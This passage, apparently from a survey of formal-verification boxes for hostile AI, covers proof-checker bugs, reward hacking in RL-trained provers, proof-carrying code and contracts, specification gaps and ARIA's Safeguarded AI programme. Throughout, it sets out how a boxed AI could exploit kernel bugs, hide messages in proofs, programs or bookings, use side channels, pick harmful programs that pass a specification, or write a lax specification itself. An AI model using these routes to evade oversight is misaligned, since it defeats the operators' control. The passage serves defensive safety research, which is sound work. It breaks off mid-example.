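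Using several kernels also gives more protection if they share little software. The memory error of August 2026 did not affect nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime, and a kernel that does not use GMP is safe from GMP's arithmetic bugs. In the discussion started by *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Jason Rute proposed occasionally translating Lean proofs into other systems, such as Coq or Metamath. Those systems have different rules and authors, so they are less likely to share Lean's errors. However, the translator would then have to be trusted too, because an error in it could turn a false theorem into a true one.

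Another way to reduce the risk is to limit what the kernels have to process. Since August 2026, Lean's kernel has rejected any number that would take up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit. This stops hostile submissions from triggering calculations so large that hardly anyone has tested them. A filter's operators could set much tighter limits on proof length, the size of numbers and the kinds of definition they allow. The filter would then reject some valid proofs, but an occasional wrong rejection would do the operators far less harm than accepting an invalid proof.

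### Checkers with proofs of their own

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker accepts a text only if it is a derivation according to the rules. Unlike testing, which can cover only some inputs, such a proof would cover them all, including any that a superintelligent AI might think of.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theorem about the checker establishes only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are consistent.

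Mario Carneiro started lean4lean to produce a verified kernel for Lean, but it was still unfinished when Rute suggested in 2025 that people who wanted more assurance should help complete it. In July 2026 it still had the Collatz bug. Verification would have exposed the bug, because anyone trying to prove that part of the kernel correct would have got stuck at the missing check.

A finished proof would still depend on someone stating the rules correctly in the theorem and on another checker, preferably one with a different design, checking the proof. It would also normally cover only the checker's source code. The faulty memory counter and the errors in GMP were in software underneath the kernel, so a proof about the kernel's source code would not have revealed them. To rule out such failures, people would have to verify the compiler, the runtime and the arithmetic library as well, or write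 a checker so simple that it hardly needs them.

### Training on accepted proofs

Developers commonly train AI provers by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at each theorem, a proof checker tests them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepted. As far as GasStationManager could tell in 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof were all trained this way.

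Training rewards the model for accepted proofs, which are not always valid. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a bug. Ten million attempts will then produce about ten false proofs, and training will reward all of them. If this makes the model exploit the bug once in a thousand attempts, the next ten million will contain 10,000 false proofs. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, and the empty proof by DeepSeek's model may be an example.

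It is unclear how much training had rewarded that trick. GasStationManager thought the model had probably learned to use it in similar situations. Chris Bailey found it interesting that the model had apparently not learned to use such a reliable trick everywhere. Rute observes that a cruder loophole would be easier to notice, because it would quickly ruin the model and the developers would never release it. Subtle bugs are more likely to remain in a finished product.

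GasStationManager also ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published solutions to a standard set of problems and found that 11 relied on compiled calculations. One that he examined with the help of OpenAI's o3 model only counted the members of a small set, which seems harmless. But a model that gets a reward for such proofs will keep producing them, and anyone who relies on one has to trust Lean's compiler too.

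One defence is to include false statements in the training set as canaries. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know that the checker has a bug. A variant is to include both a statement and its negation, so that nobody needs to know in advance which is true. However, a model may not attempt a statement that is obviously false. And if the developers discard every version of the model that proves a canary, they may be left with versions that exploit bugs only on other theorems.

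As another defence, GasStationManager tried having language models read the proofs. He gave the empty DeepSeek proof to o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the step that proved nothing. But both also rejected a second proof that the checkers had accepted, largely because they couldn't follow its compressed commands. Thomas Zhu reviewed their comments on the empty proof and found that o3 had invented some errors and Opus 4 had missed real ones. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. But a model used in a filter would have to read text from a hostile AI, which might have written it to mislead the model.

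The two main participants disagreed about how serious the problem was. GasStationManager thought that every checker would contain some bugs and that AI systems would keep finding them during training. Rute doubted this, arguing that the community could reduce the code that matters to a small, heavily inspected core, leaving only something really ingenious, such as a true kernel bug. Events in summer 2026 favour GasStationManager's view, because AI systems helped people find several true kernel bugs within a few weeks. Rute's proposal to use several checkers has also held up fairly well, since nanoda caught some of the false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted.

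An AI that has trained in this way may be good at defeating checkers before anyone puts it in a box. Operators can make that skill less useful by training the AI with one kernel and using a different one in the filter, so that it has never received a reward for exploiting the second kernel's bugs. This would not protect them from a flaw that both kernels share, or from an AI that can find bugs by reading the second kernel's code.

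## Letting out programs that carry their own proofs

Operators can learn from a one-bit filter only that a theorem follows from their axioms. People usually want a powerful AI to give them something they can use, such as a program. A filter can release a program if the AI also submits a proof that the program obeys rules the operators have written. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1990s for untrusted programs written by other people.

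Releasing a program restores some of the freedom that the one-bit filter takes from the AI, because many programs satisfy any given set of rules and the AI chooses which of them the operators receive.

### Proof-carrying code

The core of an operating system has access to everything in the computer, so it normally doesn't run outside code. But some applications would run much faster if they could install a small program there. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way to accept such a program from an untrusted source. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of the operating system, not the part of a proof assistant that accepts proofs.) The sender attaches a formal proof that the program is safe, and the combination is called proof-carrying code.

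1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This consists of some axioms, a precondition stating what will be true when the program starts, and a formula generator, which turns a program into a logical formula.
2. The sender writes a program and runs the generator on it. The resulting formula states that no instruction in the program will break the policy.
3. The sender finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the program.
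4. The receiver runs the generator on the program that arrived and checks that the attached proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the program with no further checks.

In step 4, the receiver recomputes the formula instead of using the sender's copy, for the same reason that a proof checker keeps its own copy of the theorem. If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. Tampering can go unnoticed only if the altered program still obeys the policy.

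Necula and Lee illustrate the policy with a table inside the operating system. Each user's entry holds a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. For a four-line program that uses this service, for example, the generator starts at the last line and works backwards, adding the conditions each instruction needs to be safe.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true before this line |
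|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the tag | The tag is readable and, if it is not 0, the data word is writable |
| 2 | If the tag is 0, go to line 4 | If the tag is not 0, the data word is writable |
| 3 | Write a number to the data word | The data word is writable |
| 4 | Stop | Nothing |

The formula for the whole program is the entry beside line 1. It follows immediately from the precondition, which is that the tag is readable and that the data word is writable if the tag is not 0. Without line 2, the formula would require the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the precondition, so the sender could not prove it and the program would never run.

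Necula and Lee tested their method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application should receive. They wrote several by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor, and a prototype tool generated all the proofs automatically. The receiver had to check each filter's proof only once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than those made by the other safe methods they compared, such as inserting extra checks into the code or using a safe programming language.

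The packet filters had no loops, which made the proofs easier to generate. Necula and Lee considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use of their method. A capable AI could remove that obstacle by writing the proofs itself.

The policy in these experiments restricts which parts of memory a program may use, but not what the program computes, so the sender keeps a great deal of freedom. When the tag allows it, the four-line program can write any of 2^64 numbers to the data word. A packet filter can obey the policy and still discard every message it was supposed to deliver. The formal description of the processor also leaves out its cache and timing, so a program could pass the check and still send signals by varying how long it runs.

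This was acceptable for protecting an operating system's memory, but it would be much less so for a program from a hostile AI, which could search the programs the policy allows for the most harmful one.

### The formula generator as a weak point

The receiver of proof-carrying code has to trust the formula generator as well as the proof checker. Suppose a bug made the generator ignore instructions that write to memory. The formula for the four-line program would then require only that the tag be readable, even with line 2 deleted. The sender could supply a valid proof of this formula, and the receiver would run a program that breaks the policy.

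Appel (2001) pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator is a large program. Cedilla Systems' version had 23,000 lines of C, and Appel thought it would be daunting to construct a machine-checkable proof that such a generator is correct.

His remedy was to drop the generator. Instead, the receiver describes the processor in logic, stating how each instruction affects memory and the registers (the processor's own storage slots). For an addition, the receiver states that one register now holds the sum of two others and that everything else is unchanged.

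This description includes the policy by making forbidden steps impossible. Suppose programs may read only addresses 0 to 999. A real processor would read address 1000 if instructed to, but in the description, that instruction has no next state. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state, wherever in memory the receiver loads it. The sender has to prove that the program is safe, starting from the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic.

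Appel's group described much of the Sparc processor's instruction set in about 1,600 lines of logic. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 23,000 lines of C, because the description omits floating-point arithmetic, among other things. But these omissions are harmless, since the policy treats any instruction not described as illegal.

The receiver's software used to include rules for reasoning about programs. Under this scheme, the sender must prove those rules as lemmas. This suits a proof-checking filter well, because the AI does the extra work and the operators have less to trust. They still have to trust the proof checker, the description of the processor and the policy. The scheme does not reduce residual freedom, because an AI can still choose any program that obeys the policy.

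### Hoare triples

A policy about memory says what a program must not do. To get a program that does a particular job, the operators also have to say what it must achieve. The usual notation is the Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{P} program {Q}

This means that if the precondition P is true when the program starts, then the postcondition Q is true when it finishes.

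One example is a program that should set z to the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The sign ":=" gives a variable a new value.

{true} if x < y then z := y, else z := x {z ≥ x and z ≥ y}

The precondition "true" means that x and y can be any whole numbers. To prove the triple, one works backwards from the postcondition, as the formula generator does. The postcondition holds after z := y if it holds beforehand with y in place of z. The program has two branches, so there are two things to prove:

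- If x < y, then y ≥ x and y ≥ y.
- If x is not less than y, then x ≥ x and x ≥ y.

Both are true, so the triple holds. But other programs satisfy the same specification. One is z := x² + y², which works because the square of a whole number is never less than the number itself. Another finds the larger number and adds a million to it. An AI could add any positive number instead, and that number could encode a message of any length.

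The operators can prevent this by adding "and either z = x or z = y" to the postcondition. The program must then produce the larger number, so the AI has no influence over a finished result. The AI still controls the program's text, which can carry hidden messages just as a proof can. Operators who need only the result can run the program inside the box and release just the value of z.

A standard Hoare triple does not guarantee that the program will finish. A program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, because a postcondition only has to hold if the program finishes. The operators therefore need either a separate proof that the program stops or a time limit. As with the one-bit filter, they should release any result at a fixed time.

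### The formal confinement prototype

In 2025, a small project called formal confinement applied proof-carrying code to a boxed language model. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, presented it at the *Formal Containment* event, whose announcement promised a narrow form of enforceable safety based on a forgotten literature.

The boxed model can release only programs proved to meet a user's specification. The user writes the specification in Lean as a precondition and a postcondition. The model must then write a program in Imp, a very small language that computer scientists use for teaching and research, and a Lean proof of the Hoare triple made up of the two conditions and the program. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can try again. The user receives a program only once Lean has accepted a proof for it.

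The frontier models of the time didn't do this well, even with such a simple language, and the developers hoped that later models would. They defined the verification burden as the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it, and reported burdens between 1.5 and 4.2. If a model uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) to produce a program, the proof would take another 1,500 to 4,200. That is manageable, but the figures come from toy programs and don't show how the burden would grow for software of a useful size.

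The prototype also avoids most of the leaks in Lampson's account of the confinement problem, because an Imp program can only change the values of its variables and cannot lock files or use a network. Programs in a practical language can do both, and specifying everything they may do to files, networks and screens is much harder than specifying how their results depend on their inputs.

The box's developers expect that an arbitrarily capable AI could escape through side channels. They regard formal proof as one of several layers of protection, and are betting that AI systems will get very good at writing proofs before they can defeat such a box. They left for later an important experiment in which a model would deliberately try to get subversive code past the specification.

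A hostile model would look for harmful code that the specification still allows. In *how to solve secure program synthesis*, Dougherty and his coauthors ask how anyone could ensure that only one program satisfies a specification, counting equivalent programs as one. They consider completely specifying some parts of a program, such as credit card handling, and leaving others, such as screen design, to the model. But they note that even screen design can be a security problem. A payment page could process every card correctly and still have a layout that misleads people into paying for something they don't want.

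### The cost of a proof

Language models have been able to prove some narrow properties of useful code for a while. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, had a model write file-handling code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They wanted the code to be protected against path traversal, an attack that tricks a program into opening files outside the folder it is meant to use. The model needed one attempt and 3,350 tokens to produce code that provably had this protection. The proof leaves almost everything else about the code unverified, including which permitted files it opens and what it does with them.

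Newer models can handle more demanding specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a system that translates Rust programs into Lean so that AI agents can prove them correct. For a program called "reverse", Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes. Most of the work was a lemma about the program's loop, whereas Necula and Lee's packet filters had no loops. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such proofs succeed. The agent was also given a finished program, so it had no control over what the program did.

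The agent needed three official checks to get its proof accepted. Repeated attempts are normal in this kind of work. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can fix real software faults and prove the fixes correct, an agent given a specification called the verifier about 3.3 times on average.

The one-bit filter accepts a single submission. Allowing repeated attempts is risky if the AI is hostile, because it gets several chances to attack the checker and learns how each one went. In the VeriContest system, agents can run Lean as often as they like on scratch copies before they ask for an official check. Operators of a boxed AI could use a similar, safer arrangement by putting a copy of the checker inside the box for practice and allowing only one submission to the real one. The AI could still study its copy for bugs, but it would learn nothing about the particular machine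 that runs the real checker.

### Proofs for an agent's actions

Operators can test a program before they run it, but an action such as a payment takes effect at once. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI agents, which act through tools such as email and payment services. Before each use of a tool, the agent must prove that the action will not break a contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement the agent has to prove, checks the proof and uses the tool only if the proof is correct.

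The main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency whose AI agent arranges a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds 300 euros as the agency's fee. In an imagined session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false and the booking fails. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock checks only whether the agent has proved the required statement, so it can block both actions without detecting the agency's conflict of interest or recognising the email as an attack.

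That statement depends on what the agent can see and on a model of each tool. Write C(s) if the contract holds in state s, where a state includes facts such as the money committed so far. Write D(s, s′) if, according to the tool's model, using the tool in state s could lead to state s′, even briefly. The agent has to prove two things about every state s that fits what it can see and in which the contract is active and C(s) holds:

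- There is at least one s′ for which D(s, s′) holds.
- C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The second condition covers every possible outcome, including the worst. If the agent has already committed 900 euros, it can prove that a booking with a maximum charge of 1,100 euros is allowed, but not one with a maximum of 1,101. The first condition is needed because the model might include no outcome for some use of a tool. There would then be no s′ to check, and the second condition would be vacuously true.

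The world can also change while the agent is looking for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control step at regular intervals, which takes a fresh reading and can end the contract. The agent states how many control steps its proof allows for, and the Airlock refuses the request if more than that have passed. If a proof took two minutes to find and the Airlock ran a control step every ten seconds, the proof would have to cover every change that could happen over twelve steps.

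Ciliberto and colleagues have proved in Lean that the contract holds throughout, whatever the agent does, provided certain unproved assumptions are true. One assumption is that the tool models are accurate, and it fails if a payment company charges more than the agreed maximum. Another is that the agent can reach the outside world only through the Airlock. An agent that runs on another company's servers sends that company everything it sees, and no proof covers what happens to the information there.

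The hotel ratings are another weak point. They come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats them as true. A hotel could tailor its description to get a good rating from that model.

The agent also keeps many choices. If 20 hotels qualify and all are affordable, it can fill the three nights in 20³ = 8,000 ways, enough to send a message of about 13 bits to anyone who sees the bookings. More importantly, the agency's agent can pick the qualifying hotels that pay the highest commission and spend the family's whole budget on them. It can also do nothing until the contract expires after 30 days, in which case the family gets the 300 euros back but has no trip.

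No one yet knows how well this would work in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measures for an evaluation, such as how long agents take to find proofs and how many requests expire before they find one, but report no measurements.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a similar design for financial firms, the Lean-Agent Protocol, which allows a trade only if Lean can prove that it follows the firm's rules. The paper claims decisions within microseconds and cites an average of 5 microseconds, but that figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what, and not from running the protocol. It is good evidence that a computer can evaluate simple rules quickly, but it tells us little about trades whose proofs would take longer to find.

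The translation of the rules is the least certain part of the protocol. An AI model called Aristotle turns the firm's written rules into Lean, and Rashie acknowledges that an attacker might manipulate the model into producing valid Lean code with the wrong meaning, which Lean would then enforce as written.

Even a correct translation can leave an agent a lot of freedom. One of Rashie's examples is a rule that no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day. If the available capital falls after each trade, an agent can make 20 trades of exactly 10%, each with a valid proof, and commit 88% of the money the firm started with, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12. To prevent this, the firm would need a limit on the day's total, like the family's travel budget.

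### Checking actions without a proof from the AI

Some related designs don't require the AI to find a proof. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the agent describes its intended action in a strict format. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then checks the action against the safety rules. However, the operators have to trust the solver, which is usually far more complicated than a proof checker, and they can use only rules that it can decide in a reasonable time. The agent can still take any action that those rules allow.

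In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a property of the gate instead of a property of each action. They used Dafny to verify PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools. Their proof represents the AI as a procedure with no code. Dafny has no information about this procedure except the type of answer it returns, so the proof has to work for every action the AI could request. Once the proof is complete, the framework can handle requests without further proofs, and the proof holds however capable or hostile the AI is.

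The result covers only effects that pass through the framework. An AI that found a bug in the underlying Python software, the operating system or the hardware could bypass the gate. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let attackers gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly ten years. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from such flaws. The operators also have to trust the Dafny verifier, the Dafny compiler and the policy they are enforcing.

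Within those limits, the AI may request any action with any contents. If the policy lets it send messages to a particular address, it has an ordinary text channel to the people who read them. It can write anything in those messages, because the proof does not cover whether they are true or manipulative.

The AI has much less freedom when the rules determine the output completely. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems attach machine-checkable proofs to their answers. One of its case studies is calculating a tax bill. If the tax rules and a person's signed documents fix the amount due, the AI can only supply the right amount or fail to answer. A self-driving car, another of the case studies, can usually obey the rules of the road in many ways.

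Their system shows only that the answer follows from the documents and the rules, without assuming that the documents are genuine or the rules are right. Before acting on an answer, the user stores an unalterable cryptographic record of the answer and its proof, and reveals the proof only if there is an audit. If the AI is hostile, the auditor should be a program, because the AI could have hidden a message in the proof even though it had no choice about the tax.

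## What a proved specification leaves open

A specification is the formal statement that the AI has to prove about its answer, program or plan. A filter that releases programs with proofs attached enforces only what the operators wrote in the specification, not everything they had in mind. A proof therefore guarantees safety only if the specification rules out everything harmful, and people leave things out even when they specify simple, familiar tasks.

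### A sorting program

Suppose the operators want a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. Their specification requires that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. The AI submits a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof is valid and the filter releases the program.

The operators forgot to require that the output contain the numbers from the input. The most obvious fixes also leave gaps, for example with the list 3, 1, 2, 1.

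| Specification of the output | What a program may still return for 3, 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and using exactly the values found in the input | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| In order, with each value appearing as often as it does in the input | Only 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification fully determines the output, but not how long the program takes to produce it. A program could try every order of the list until it found the sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. A proof that the program eventually finishes would not rule out this program. The specification also doesn't restrict how much memory the program uses, or whether it saves a copy of the list or sends one over a network.

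If the list contains records instead of plain numbers, even the output is no longer fixed. Ten people called Smith can appear in 3,628,800 different orders in an address list sorted by surname, and the choice of order can carry almost 22 bits of information. If the operators notice this gap, they can close it by requiring people with the same surname to stay in their original order.

### Choosing among the programs that pass

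When a filter releases programs, the AI can still choose any program that satisfies the specification, including one with harmful effects that the specification doesn't mention.

A human programmer who meets the written requirements will usually meet the unwritten ones too, because they know what a sorting program is for. A hostile AI can use the same knowledge to find the program that does the most damage. It might submit one that sorts every list correctly but runs a million times slower whenever the list contains a particular number. Anyone who knew the number could stall the system by adding it to a list.

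Each condition the operators add rules out some programs. But they can't prove that they have added enough conditions, because "everything we care about" is not a formal statement that a program could be checked against.

### The test of lean-zip

A 2026 test looked for gaps of this kind in lean-zip, a program that reads and writes the widely used zlib compression format. Ten AI agents built it and proved it correct in Lean, with proofs much more ambitious than those in the sorting example. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

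A program that only copied its input when compressing and decompressing would satisfy that theorem, since the data would come back intact, but it wouldn't make the data smaller. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression method and the checksums that detect damaged data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author gave the code to a Claude agent to attack. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to see whether it fails. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known faults in other zlib software. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

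One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive lists the compressed size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

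The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs the proved program. To store an array, the runtime reserves the requested number of bytes plus 24 for bookkeeping. It keeps this total as a 64-bit number, which returns to 0 after 2^64 − 1. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore produced a total of 23, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The program could then read much more data into that space, overwriting whatever was next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to the test in April 2026.

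The result is good evidence that verification prevents accidental mistakes in the code it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* compares it with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified compiler. That study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

The lean-zip case is weaker evidence about programs from a hostile AI, because nothing suggests that its agents were trying to cause harm. A hostile author that knew about the runtime bug could have written a program that satisfied every theorem and still triggered the overflow. Fuzzing might have missed this if the program triggered the overflow only when given a particular 16-byte password, which random inputs would almost never include.

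A hostile compressor could also leak a user's secrets a few bits at a time by choosing which of the many valid zlib encodings to use for each file. This wouldn't violate the theorem that decompression returns the original, because every valid encoding of a file decompresses to that file.

### World models and guaranteed safe AI

The theorems about lean-zip concern data inside a computer. Some researchers want proofs about physical systems too, such as vehicles, power grids and laboratory equipment. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework the next year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

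- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model

A simple example is a program that controls a water tank's pump. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 5 cm a minute, the level never rises while the pump is off, and the sensor is wrong by at most 2 cm. Once a minute, the program reads the sensor and runs the pump for the next minute only if the reading is below 90 cm.

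The proof is short. If the pump runs, the true level was below 92 cm, so a minute later it is below 97 cm. If the pump doesn't run, the level doesn't rise. A tank that starts below 97 cm therefore stays below 97 cm.

Rain falling into the tank, a stuck sensor, or a switch that failed to turn off the pump would make the theorem useless, although the proof would still be valid. The specification also permits a program that never pumps any water, or one that wears out the pump by switching it on and off.

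The main argument for this approach is that a proof, unlike testing, covers every situation in the world model. One proposed use is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another is AI hardware that stops working after a set time or outside a set area.

The specification can also be a limit on risk. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. However, such a bound depends on the world model being right. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to ε when the model is accurate, and the probability that the model is wrong in some relevant way is δ. Then

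P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the total is still about 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it. When the designer is an honest engineer, δ depends on how carefully people built the model. It could be much higher when the designer is a hostile AI, because the AI can search for a design that relies on the model's errors.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbolic systems, not to the world. For example, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't cause a failure in the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On these figures, perfect software would have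 reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models of the most serious threats. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The measurements needed for such a simulation are also missing. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce over a million petabytes.

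Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he likens the required biology to a thousand years of progress in the field. He generally supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he was attacking a much more ambitious proposal than supporters had made. The commenter said they wanted to check whether a synthesiser was making something known to be harmful, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The commenter also complained that Dickson didn't properly discuss the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and treated it as essentially the same as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

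A narrow guarantee is enough for many purposes. A synthesiser that won't make known pathogens would stop most people who wanted to make one. But narrow guarantees work less well against an AI that can design new sequences. A virus with a genome of 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ from it by one letter and about four billion that differ by two. If the machine blocks only exact matches, all of these get through. If it also blocks similar sequences, someone has to decide how similar is too similar, and the proof can't supply that biological judgement.

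Dickson also argues that if proofs that drones can't crash were practical, some would already exist, because they would be extremely valuable. Ammann's thesis suggests their absence is partly because proofs used to require too much work as systems grew larger, which AI is changing. By 2026 this was clearly true of software, as lean-zip shows. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help prove theorems. Faster software proofs don't refute his view that AI would help much less with modelling the world and writing specifications, at least until it was superintelligent, which would be too late.

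Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect model. A proof may describe a safe machine, but the buyer still has to know that their machine matches the description and has no hidden components or manufacturing defects. A user of an internet chatbot cannot tell whether the proof matches the system that is answering. He concludes that physical guarantees would require continuous inspection. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem and suggests that existing work on supply-chain security and secure hardware could help.

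### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In early 2024, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

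The programme has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a team that would train specialised AI for the programme, but he now thought ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that plan and spent the money on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

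ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely.

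By October 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each team will work in eight-week cycles while a separate red team attacks its work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding notice, the deadline for the current round is 31 October, and results are due on 30 November. Theoretical work on modelling physical systems continues, with 15 of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list still active. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

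ARIA said it moved towards software for reasons of speed and urgency, so the move doesn't prove Dickson right. But the programme has not yet produced the kind of evidence that would prove him wrong, such as a physical system operating under a strong guarantee against a capable adversary. The new direction has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

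### Certifying a friendly AI

The most ambitious specification yet suggested for a filter is "this AI is friendly", meaning the AI will reliably act in humanity's interests. Christiano proposed it in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. A boxed AI called Hal submits the code of another AI, and a trusted program tests whether that AI is certifiably friendly. If it is, the program destroys Hal, runs the new AI and lets it send one message out of the box.

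Yudkowsky replied that he saw very little chance of this being useful. It would help only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and certify a mind it had built, but still couldn't build a friendly AI themselves. He thought anyone who could certify such a mind could almost certainly build a friendly AI directly.

His reason was that the proof methods he had in mind follow an AI from the beginning. Trusted people build a fairly simple AI, which then modifies itself perhaps a billion times and proves before each change that it will keep its original aims. These proofs preserve existing good intentions, so they would not work on a finished mind from a hostile source. Checking such a mind would require much stronger methods.

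Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was underestimating how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Without knowing how to prove an AI friendly themselves, people would need only a formal language in which they could define friendliness and a superhuman mind could find a proof. He admitted that this might be just as hard as the original problem, because even stating the definition is "incredibly difficult".

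Christiano is right that the AI can write the proof, but stating the theorem is still difficult. One commenter in the thread wrote, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." Nobody has written an adequate formal definition of friendliness.

Another commenter argued that people who understood friendliness and intelligence well enough to certify a friendly AI could simply build one. The commenter compared certifying a hostile AI's creation to making space suits for horses, which nobody needed because by the time people could reach the moon, they could also build electric rovers. The reply was that people might learn how to build a powerful AI long before they knew how to make it friendly, and that recognising a solution is often easier than finding one.

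A compromise is to certify only AIs derived from a program X that the operators already know is friendly. Hal must submit a new program, a list of changes that turn X into it, and a proof that each change preserves friendliness. This uses Yudkowsky's own method and rejects any mind that Hal designed from scratch. The filter would reject many friendly AIs, but a more serious limitation is that the operators must already have X. With X, they can build a friendly AI themselves, and Hal only helps them improve it.

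Cryptography gives some idea of how hard the definition would be to get right. A comment in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a later forum discussion, argues that proving an AI friendly looks much harder and more error-prone than proving an encryption method secure. Cryptographers have had decades to improve their definitions and proofs, and the designers of a friendly AI might not. A response in the same discussion describes two mistakes that a definition of safety could contain, neither of which a proof checker can detect. The definition might fail to express what its authors value, or it might express their values correctly, but those values would have catastrophic results they hadn't foreseen.

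### When the AI writes the specification

Writing specifications is slow, so operators will be tempted to describe what they want in ordinary language and have the AI translate it into logic. This would break the rule that the AI must not choose the theorem. The AI could plan a harmful program first and then write a specification that allows it, instead of having to search for a harmful program that satisfies somebody else's specification.

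The gap may be hard to see. Suppose the operators want a purchasing program that never spends more than its budget. The AI offers this condition:

budget − spent ≥ 0

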